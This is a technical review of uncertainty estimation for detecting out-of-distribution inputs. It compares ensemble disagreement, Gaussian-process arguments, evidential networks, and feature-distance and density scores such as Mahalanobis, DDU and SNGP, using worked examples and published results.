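When a single classifier outputs 50% "cat" and 50% "dog", the output does not show whether the photograph is ambiguous or the classifier lacks knowledge, but comparing several classifiers may. All of them should be unsure if the photograph is ambiguous, whereas each may have learned a different answer if the training data did not determine one. Their disagreement can therefore serve as a detection score, and unlike Outlier Exposure or CCU, it needs no auxiliary outliers.

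### Getting several predictions for one input

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data almost equally well. Bayesian inference gives each setting a posterior probability, proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was before training) times the probability it assigns to the training labels. The Bayesian prediction is the average of all the settings' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for a large network, so engineers approximate it with predictions from a few settings.

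During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units on every pass. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at test time, so repeated passes of one input through a single network give different predictions. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random initial weights. The last-layer Laplace approximation takes one trained network and replaces its last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would make the network fit the training data much worse, and wide where it would make little difference. Each sample from the Gaussian gives a slightly different classifier.

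Ensembles take the most compute because each member is trained separately. Methods that need less compute can produce members that are too similar. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) applied dropout only just before the last layer, so all its predictions for an input came from the same features, as with last-layer Laplace. If those features do not distinguish an airplane from a dog, none of the sampled classifiers will.

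### Splitting the entropy

Suppose $M$ members make predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$. The entropy $H$ of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Expected entropy is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. Mutual information measures how far those predictions lie from their average, and it is zero when the predictions are all identical. The name refers to how much information the label and the choice of member give about each other. Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

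The table shows three invented cases for the cat-and-dog classifier. The unit is the bit, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss.

| Input | Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat | All say 50% cat, 50% dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | Half are certain it is a cat, half that it is a dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Airplane | All are certain it is a dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

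Total entropy cannot separate the blurred cat from the fox, because the average prediction is the same for both. Mutual information flags the fox but not the cat, as a detector should, though both scores miss the airplane.

### Evidence for disagreement

Disagreement works as a detection score if the plausible models agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Valdenegro-Toro, whose lecture notes favour model uncertainty for OOD detection, expects this pattern, with epistemic uncertainty close to zero inside the training set and high outside it. But the notes recommend confidence and entropy as scores for classifiers, and neither separates disagreement from uncertainty that the models share. In the notes' example, a digit classifier with Monte Carlo dropout reached an AUROC of 97% on pictures of clothing, but the score was entropy, so the result does not show how much disagreement contributed.

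In December 2025, Hofman and colleagues tested disagreement directly by comparing three measures of epistemic uncertainty. Each measure estimates the loss that the averaged prediction could avoid if the true label probabilities were known. With log loss, the measure is mutual information. With squared error, it is the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and their mean. With zero-one loss, which counts only wrong labels, it is how much more probability the members give to their own most probable label than to the ensemble's most probable label.

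The table gives AUROC for an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| OOD images | Mutual information | Squared error | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| Places365 | 85.6% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| House numbers | 87.2% | 86.8% | 77.6% |

Mutual information also performed best with dropout and Laplace, and with ImageNet or photographs of food as the ID data. The zero-one measure is weaker because it ignores how confident the members are. If one gives "cat" 90% and another gives it 60%, both predict "cat", so the measure is zero. The squared-error measure nearly matched mutual information on CIFAR-10 but sometimes did much worse on ImageNet. With dropout, its AUROC for house numbers was 58.0%, compared with 96.9% for mutual information, possibly because individual probabilities can be tiny with a thousand classes, and squaring their differences makes those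 differences even smaller.

These results help an engineer choose a measure of disagreement, but they do not show that disagreement beats confidence or total entropy, because the OOD comparison left out both. In Meinke and Hein's tests, the confidence of a single ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 87.3% at detecting CIFAR-100 images, slightly above the ensemble's 86.0%, although the models were trained differently. Hofman and colleagues caution that the advantage of mutual information may depend on the type of distribution shift, and they recommend total uncertainty for selective prediction.

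### When doubt leaves no room for disagreement

Members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. If one member assigns 90% to cat and another assigns 90% to dog, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If one assigns 60% to cat and the other 60% to dog, it falls to 0.03 bits, even though the entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit in both cases. An OOD input that makes every member uncertain will therefore have high entropy and low mutual information.

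*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found this pattern with ImageNet-200 as the ID data. Mutual information did poorly because it subtracts expected entropy, which was itself a good score. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because they fool classifiers, where mutual information was the best score. The paper suggests that the ensemble members' predictions there were confident enough to disagree. It describes a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement can reveal that a model is confidently copying an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it.

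*Position* tested an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 classifiers on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. House numbers were more common among high-entropy inputs, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of ID images. Mutual information also rose with expected entropy, so the two were not separate signals. The paper cites three other studies in which measures of aleatoric uncertainty detected OOD inputs better than epistemic ones.

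This seems to contradict the 87.2% that Hofman and colleagues got for the same two datasets with an ensemble of the same size. But *Position* first sorts the inputs by bounds on their total entropy, so in effect it compares ID and OOD images with similar entropy. House numbers could have higher mutual information overall simply because their entropy is higher, and still have no more of it than ID images with similar entropy. If so, mutual information would have a good AUROC but add little information beyond entropy.

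*Position* also argues that disagreement has a ceiling. With $M$ equally weighted members, mutual information cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 2.32 bits for five members. Very strange inputs might therefore get the same score as mildly strange ones. But five members reach the ceiling only when each is certain of a different class, and an input with that score is already easy to flag. Confident agreement, as with the airplane, is a more serious problem for detection because no threshold can catch it.

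### Why the Gaussian-process argument does not carry over to ordinary networks

The best theoretical support for disagreement comes from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After training, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

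$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ holds those between $x_*$ and each training input, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. This variance measures how much the functions that fit the data disagree at $x_*$.

A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2}$, where $l$ sets how quickly the covariance fades with distance. The first term of the variance is then 1 everywhere, and the second is large only near training inputs. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) points out that the second term resembles an estimate of the density of the training data. The variance is therefore high where training data are sparse, as a detection score should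 be.

A neural network with suitable random priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide, with a kernel that depends on the activation function. Researchers can then compute the Bayesian answer exactly, so a crude approximation cannot explain poor detection. Henning and colleagues found that the comparison with density does not hold for ReLU networks, because the variance before training varies between inputs and the kernel does not behave like a measure of distance.

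For example, if a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so its output at $x=1$ determines its output at every positive $x$. The table gives the variance after one noise-free observation at $x=1$, with $l=1$ for the RBF kernel.

| New input | Variance with RBF kernel | Variance with ReLU kernel, no biases |
|---|---|---|
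| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

All the ReLU functions that fit the observation agree at $x=10$, even though the only training input is far away. Adding biases removes this perfect agreement, but it does not make the variance follow the density of the data.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, tested several kernels on two clusters of points in the plane. The RBF kernel's variance followed the clusters closely, and the ReLU kernel's variance followed them less closely. Networks of ordinary width behaved much like their infinitely wide counterparts when the researchers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally demanding way to sample from the posterior. The choice of architecture can help, since networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the RBF kernel. In another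 test, an infinitely wide ReLU network assigned lower uncertainty to a picture of clothing than to one of the digits it was meant to recognise. The researchers had selected the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain picture of clothing, so the result shows that the two groups overlap but not how well the score works on average.

A prior that improves predictions can make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating function with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel, which assumes that the function repeats. The periodic kernel had about half the squared error on test data (0.014 against 0.029), but its variance stayed low far outside the range of the training data. If the function repeats, the low variance is justified because the predictions there will be good, but it is still a bad detection score because it doesn't distinguish these distant inputs from inputs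 near the training data.

An RBF kernel on pixels would not solve the problem for photographs. D'Angelo and Henning note that this way of estimating density is likely to get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. Their demonstrations mostly use low-dimensional data and treat the task as regression, so they disprove a general guarantee for Bayesian networks but are not evidence of how a particular image classifier will perform.

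### Whether disagreement disappears with enough data

Li and colleagues argue against using epistemic uncertainty for detection because more data can remove it. With unlimited ID data, they argue, the posterior would collapse onto one setting of the weights, and mutual information would be zero for every input. OOD inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as being OOD.

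They illustrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation. Using features from an ImageNet network, they trained a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and performance worsened, approaching that of a single network.

The argument assumes that enough ID data would settle the model's predictions everywhere. Henning and colleagues give an extreme example with only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one, no uncertainty remains, even far from the data. A linear layer on fixed features behaves similarly. Enough ID data that vary in every feature direction determine its weights, and the same weights apply to OOD inputs.

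More flexible models can stay uncertain outside the range of their data, even when that data is unlimited. In a Gaussian process with the kernel $e^{-|x-x'|}$, unlimited data between 0 and 1 still leave a variance of $1-e^{-2}$, or about 0.86, at $x=2$. With an RBF kernel, the variance there would eventually vanish in theory, because the functions are so smooth that knowing one exactly on an interval determines it everywhere, but this would take an impractical amount of data.

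The location of the ID data also matters. Suppose ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. ID inputs can then occur anywhere, so even a flexible model could learn the label probabilities at every point with unlimited data. An input at 2 would have no epistemic uncertainty, but it would be 7.4 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one. Li and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds here regardless of the model.

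Disagreement can still rank inputs correctly even as it shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose a linear regression has two features, a prior variance of 1 for each weight, and label noise with a variance of 1. In the ID data, the features are uncorrelated and have a mean of 0, and their variances are 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The table compares the variance of the prediction for an ID input with features (1, 0.1) and an OOD input with features (1, 3).

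| Training inputs | Variance for the ID input | Variance for the OOD input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 4.5 | 303 |
| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 0.089 | 448 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000020 | 0.00090 | 450 |

Both variances shrink almost to zero, but the OOD input's variance stays hundreds of times larger, so ranking inputs by variance would still work. A detector that used total uncertainty would lose this signal, because the variance would contribute less and less to the sum.

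This matters for Li and colleagues' experiment because they plotted the confidence of the averaged prediction, not mutual information. As the posterior narrows, the averaged prediction must approach a single network's, whether or not mutual information still ranks inputs well. Hofman and colleagues' results suggest that it can. When they applied last-layer Laplace to a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs, mutual information reached an AUROC of 93.5% on CIFAR-100 and 78.9% on ImageNet-O.

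There is also evidence that Bayesian methods help when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) used at most 5,000 training examples of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, and Bayesian scores beat the corresponding scores from a single network. This fits Li and colleagues' view that the benefit depends on having little data. However, Raina and Schmah's new scores use the average logits of the sampled networks, so some of the gain may come from averaging out errors rather than from measuring disagreement.

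### Evidential and prior networks

Evidential networks are designed to get the same information from a single pass through one network. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) lists them with Bayesian networks and ensembles among the main approaches to uncertainty. An evidential network typically outputs the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, rather than a single set. The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the parameters. A large $S$ means the distribution is tightly concentrated around this average.

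For the cat-and-dog classifier, the parameters (100, 100) and (1, 1) both give an average of 50% for each class. The first pair represents near-certainty that the probabilities are even, and its mutual information is 0.004 bits. The second treats every split between cat and dog as equally plausible, and its mutual information is 0.28 bits. In principle, the network could output the first pair for a blurred cat and the second for a fox.

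It is difficult to teach the network when to do so. The probability of a single observed label depends only on the Dirichlet distribution's average, which is the same for (100, 100) and (1, 1), so the label alone cannot show which output is better. One common loss averages the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution, and it favours more concentrated distributions regardless of how much data there is. For either label, the loss is 1.00 with (1, 1) and 0.70 with (100, 100), using natural logarithms. Designers usually add a penalty to counter this, but the network's epistemic uncertainty estimate then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

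Prior networks also output a Dirichlet distribution, but they learn from auxiliary outliers as well as ID data. They are trained to output a concentrated distribution for ID inputs and a flat one, such as (1, 1), for outliers. This lets them represent an ambiguous cat differently from an outlier, which Outlier Exposure cannot do with its single uniform target. But like Outlier Exposure, they depend on the choice of outliers.

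## Distance and density in feature space as uncertainty

Ensembles need several trained networks, and their members can still agree confidently on a label for an airplane. Measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training data takes less computation. Researchers first used such distances as detection scores and later began to report them as epistemic uncertainty. This reverses the practice of using a classifier's confidence as a detection score. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, still includes the improbability of an input's features among its measures of epistemic uncertainty.

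### The Mahalanobis distance

After their work on GAN-generated outliers, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score for classifiers that are already trained. It takes four steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the features $f(x)$ that enter its last layer.
2. Average the features of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$.
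3. Compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, from the differences between each input's features and its class mean.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences in directions where members of a class vary a lot. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has two features, with cats centred on (0, 0) and dogs on (6, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5. The last column gives the confidence that follows from these two Gaussians if cats and dogs are equally common.

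| Input | Features | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (0, 0) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Blurred cat | (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| Airplane | (0, 2) | 16 | 25 | 16 | 0.99 |

The airplane's ordinary distance from the cats is 2 and the blurred cat's is 3, but the airplane's Mahalanobis distance is much larger because cats hardly vary in the second feature. Confidence depends only on the difference between the two squared distances, which is 9 for both the typical cat and the airplane.

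Lee and colleagues justify modeling each class's features as Gaussian by pointing out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the softmax form. Other feature distributions can lead to the same form, however, so a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian features. Better support comes from their finding that assigning each input to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax classifier.

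They also added two refinements. The first changes each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which separated ID from OOD inputs more clearly in their tests. The second takes a weighted sum of distances computed at several layers. The table shows how well each version detected house numbers as OOD inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers detected when accepting 95% of ID images |
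|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 89.9% | 32.5% |
| Distance alone | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| Distance with changed pixels | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Distance at several layers | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| Distance with both refinements | 99.1% | 96.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the refinements, which Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 house-number images. When they tuned on artificially altered in-distribution images instead, AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it fell from 98.4% to 84.4%, which was still above the 79.5% obtained using confidence as the score.

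### Feature density as epistemic uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, turned this kind of score into an explicit uncertainty estimate. Their method, DDU, fits one Gaussian per class to the features $z$, each with its own covariance, and adds them up:

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the share of training inputs in class $y$. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the ordinary softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty, but DDU relies on it only where the density is high.

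Mukhoti and colleagues tested this split on handwritten digits, many of them deliberately ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but took almost any value on clothing. Density separated digits from clothing but did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones.

They call low density epistemic uncertainty because an unseen input should have low density and high epistemic uncertainty, and adding it to the training set should raise the density and reduce the uncertainty. The match is only partial. A hairless cat may be rare in the training photographs but easy to label, so its features can have low density even when the classifier has nothing left to learn about it. If the features stay fixed, doubling the training data without changing its distribution leaves the fitted density about the same, but epistemic uncertainty should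 shrink.

There is evidence, however, that density is useful for more than detection. In active learning, a model repeatedly selects which unlabelled inputs a person should label next, and it learns faster if it selects inputs for which it has little relevant training data. On ordinary digits, selecting inputs by density took a network to 90% accuracy after 160 labels, compared with 245 for softmax entropy. With 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, selecting by density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while selecting by entropy never gave more than about 50%, presumably because it kept picking ambiguous digits, which a label could not clarify.

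The table gives Mukhoti and colleagues' AUROCs for detecting OOD images with CIFAR-10 classifiers. DUQ and SNGP are earlier methods that build distance into the network's output layer.

| Method and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ, distance to nearest class | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP, entropy | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
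| DDU, density | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Five-network ensemble, mutual information | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

DDU matched the ensemble using only one network. On ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to fool classifiers, its AUROC was only 59.4% with a ResNet-50 and 63.2% with a wider version. Both scores were still better than entropy's, which was at chance.

DUQ's distance-based score can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones without a second number. DUQ gives each class a centre and scores an input by $e^{-d^2/2l^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest centre and $l$ sets the scale. If the centres are at −2 and 2, an ambiguous input at 0 and an unfamiliar one at 4 are both 2 away from the nearest centre, so they get the same score.

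### SNGP and distance in the output layer

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start with the prediction that is best in the worst case, when the labels of OOD inputs could be anything. This prediction is CCU's mixture of the classifier's output and a uniform prediction. It depends on the probability that an input is ID, which is difficult to estimate, and Liu and colleagues propose distance from the training data as a guide.

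They call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's average squared distance to the training inputs. This definition can fail if taken literally. If half the data is at −3 and half at 3, the average squared distance is 9 at the midpoint and 18 at either cluster, so a distance-aware model would be least uncertain at the midpoint, where there is no data.

A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process that has an RBF kernel on the features, so its variance is high in gaps between training features as well as far outside them. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow, so SNGP passes the features through 1,024 random cosine functions and applies a last-layer Laplace approximation to the result.

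Each logit then has a mean and a variance, and SNGP averages the softmax over logits drawn from that distribution. The variance alone has a modest effect. If the mean logit for "dog" is 2 higher than the one for "cat", the confidence in "dog" is 0.88 with no variance and 0.82 when each logit has a variance of 1. In an exact Gaussian process, the mean logits also return to zero far from the data, which brings the confidence down to $1/K$.

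A distance between features is useful only if it reflects a difference between inputs. SNGP therefore also applies spectral normalization, which shrinks a layer's weight matrix whenever its largest singular value exceeds a set limit. This value is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The table shows the effect of each part of SNGP for a CIFAR-10 classifier, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

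| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1% | 83.5% |
| Spectral normalization only | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Gaussian process layer only | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| SNGP | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 96.4% | 88.8% |

SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image, and the ensemble took 38. On text, SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting requests outside a chatbot's 150 services from 89.7% to 96.9%. Its large gain on house numbers is less certain, because SNGP did no better there than an ordinary network in Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison, although they used a different score and metric.

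### Feature collapse

SNGP and DDU both constrain the network to prevent feature collapse, in which the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, so distance and density can't separate them. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from trucks doesn't need to preserve the differences between cats and dogs, so it can give a dog the same features as a cat.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, which put a point from an empty region on top of one of the classes. They studied networks that end in a Gaussian process, where the usual training objective makes matters worse. It contains the penalty $\log|K+\sigma^2 I|$, where $K$ holds the kernel values between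 training inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and the network can lower this penalty by moving features closer together.

The remedy is to keep distances between features within fixed multiples of distances between inputs, which is known as a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;\leq\; \|f(x)-f(x')\| \;\leq\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. DUQ encourages this with a penalty on the network's gradients, which is slow and sensitive to its weight. Reversible networks can guarantee it but need much more memory. SNGP and DDU combine spectral normalization with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha<1$, then

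$$\|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\geq\; \|x-x'\| - \|g(x)-g(x')\| \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|$$

By the same reasoning, the distance can grow by a factor of at most $1+\alpha$. These limits multiply across blocks, so with $\alpha=0.5$ and ten blocks, a distance can shrink to a thousandth of its size or grow 58-fold. The guarantee therefore rules out total collapse but not severe distortion. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also found that batch normalization, which SNGP leaves unconstrained, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

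In their tests with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, one Gaussian-process method had an AUROC of 49.8% without the constraint and 95.9% with it. A second method rose from 87.6% to 95.8%. But the unconstrained networks also lacked residual connections, so the gains cannot be attributed to spectral normalization alone. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) tests spectral normalization and a Gaussian process layer separately in a two-dimensional example. Spectral normalization alone improved the features, but the network was still confident far from the data. The Gaussian process layer alone still gave high confidence to OOD points because their features had collapsed.

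SNGP can also lose its uncertainty away from the data as the training set grows, which the constraint does not prevent. Its cosine functions are fixed and finite in number, so enough data determines their weights and leaves little uncertainty anywhere, as with any linear layer on fixed features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP was very uncertain in a gap between training points when trained on 1,000 points, but about as certain there as on the data when trained on a million. Their method, DUE, approximates the Gaussian process differently and stayed uncertain in the gap.

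### Whether tighter classes help

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested whether packing each class more tightly makes OOD inputs easier to detect, as it should if they fall between the classes. Adding CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls features towards their class mean, lowered average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%, though it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 93.4%. The detector was a small network, trained on noise and house numbers, that combined Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class means and entropy.

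Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room for OOD inputs to stand apart and make the covariance matrix unreliable. The evidence for any effect is weak, because the comparison used one random seed, and when Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%. The paper also uses "feature collapse" differently, to mean that features vary mostly along one direction, so it does not test the bi-Lipschitz constraint.

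The plain Mahalanobis score depends heavily on the network. In Ray's baselines it reached an AUROC of 60.7% on house numbers, while Lee and colleagues reported 93.9%.

### What a classifier's features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that no distance measure can reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs if the network never learned the features that distinguish them. They trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

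Li and colleagues tested how well the features of larger models separate ID from OOD images by training a linear classifier on both, which a real detector could not do. For four ImageNet models, even this classifier could not separate ImageNet from the hardest OOD collection. For the largest model they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, it still fell more than five AUROC points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but that is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

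The other problem is that uninformative features may outnumber the useful ones. Suppose an OOD input differs from its nearest class by 4 standard deviations in one feature and looks typical in all the others. Distance measured on that feature alone would have an AUROC of 99.5%. With 512 independent features, the squared distances of ID inputs average 512 with a standard deviation of 32. The unusual feature adds only 16 to the OOD input's expected squared distance, so AUROC falls to about 64%.

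Li and colleagues measured this loss by reducing the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, computed from ID and OOD images together, and keeping whichever number gave the best AUROC. The Mahalanobis score improved by an average of over 10 points across the four ImageNet models. This is an upper estimate, since they chose the features using the OOD data they were trying to detect. For one model, the components that best detected ImageNet-OOD also worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. An engineer cannot know which features to keep without knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

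### Density models of raw inputs

A density model trained directly on images does not depend on what a classifier learned, but it can still fail as a detector. PixelCNN++, for example, predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities to get a likelihood for the whole image. In their paper on Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood as the detection score. The AUROC for house numbers was 15.8%, which means the model usually assigned a higher likelihood to a picture of a house number than to a CIFAR-10 photograph.

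A simple Gaussian model can fail in the same way. Suppose each of an ID image's 3,072 pixel values independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD images are flatter, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a model that fits the ID data perfectly, the log-density of an OOD pixel is on average 0.375 higher than that of an ID pixel, which adds up to about 1,150 over the whole image. Practically every OOD image therefore has a higher density than every ID image.

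Hendrycks and colleagues improved PixelCNN++ as a detector by training it further with auxiliary outliers. They added a penalty that applies unless an outlier is less likely than an ID image by a set margin. This raised the AUROC on house numbers to 75.8%, a large gain, but the detector is still mediocre. The outliers also shaped the model's likelihood, so it no longer describes the ID data alone.

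Better density models do not reliably make better detectors either. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP models of several sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. AUROC eventually fell as the models fitted the faces better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies without having trained on them. When the researchers fitted Gaussians to ImageNet features and gradually replaced the measured covariance with an identity matrix, the fit got worse but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

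### Why density alone does not settle the question

The probability that an input is OOD depends on its density under both the ID and OOD distributions and on how common OOD inputs are, as in CCU's formula. A density model of the training data gives only the ID density. Li and colleagues show why this isn't enough with the two normal distributions used earlier, where ID inputs have a mean of 0 and OOD inputs a mean of 2. Inputs at −2 and 2 have the same ID density, but the OOD density is higher than the ID density at 2 and about 400 times lower at −2.

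Scoring inputs by their true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5% here, and the best possible score gives 92.1%. A model with its mean far to the left of all the data would fit badly but still reach 92.1%, because its density falls steadily from left to right, so a worse fit can give better detection.

Density also depends on the scale used to measure the input. If a brightness value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. Recording the square of the brightness instead makes the first value nine times as dense as the second, although the images are the same. The ratio of two distributions' densities at the same input does not change, because the new scale multiplies both by the same factor.

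The level of detail a model tracks also matters. Suppose half the training photographs show cats of 10 breeds and half show dogs of 1,000 breeds, with all breeds equally common within each species. A model that tracks breeds would assign each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed, which is correct but useless for detecting airplanes. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should model only the attributes that separate ID from OOD inputs, and that these attributes depend on what the user counts as OOD.

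One proposed alternative is to test whether an input is typical, rather than whether its density is high. If an image consists of 3,072 independent standard normal values, the all-zero image has the highest density, but real samples have a length of about 55. The all-zero image is therefore highly atypical in length, but its average value of 0 is typical, so the result again depends on which property one measures.

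### Why a distance is not yet a probability

You can't interpret a Mahalanobis distance of 16 as a probability without comparing it with the distances of other inputs. Suppose 1% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs have distances above a threshold, and each of these inputs raises an alarm. The table shows how to interpret an alarm among 100,000 inputs.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
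|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 900 | 84.7% |

The two rows have the same distance and threshold and differ only in the share of OOD inputs, which cannot be determined from the ID training data.

Even a correct probability that an input is OOD is not the probability that its prediction is wrong. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of the 999 flagged ID inputs in the first row, and all the flagged OOD inputs belong to new classes, so their predicted labels are wrong. Then about 14% of the flagged predictions are wrong, although only 4.8% of the flagged inputs are OOD. If OOD inputs have changed only in appearance, the classifier may still label many of them correctly.

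Mukhoti and colleagues give a related reason not to take label probabilities from the density model. The Gaussian mixture that best describes the features is generally not the one that best predicts the labels. In their example with noisy labels, the fitted mixture gave a confident prediction for an ambiguous point. DDU therefore uses the softmax for label probabilities and keeps the density as a separate number with no calibrated scale.

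Results for the wider family of methods are mixed. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) found that methods that estimate uncertainty from a single pass through one network detect OOD inputs well but are poorly calibrated under distribution shift. SNGP was better calibrated in Liu and colleagues' own tests, where its calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 9.0%, compared with 15.3% for an ordinary network and 8.7% for an ensemble. Unlike DDU, SNGP uses distance to compute its class probabilities, and some later methods also calibrate the two together.

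## Why the best score differs from task to task

The best score depends on the decision it supports. Inputs need to be ranked differently for each of three tasks: telling where an input came from, avoiding wrong predictions, and finding mistakes that a better model would not make. The rankings would differ even if every relevant probability were known exactly.

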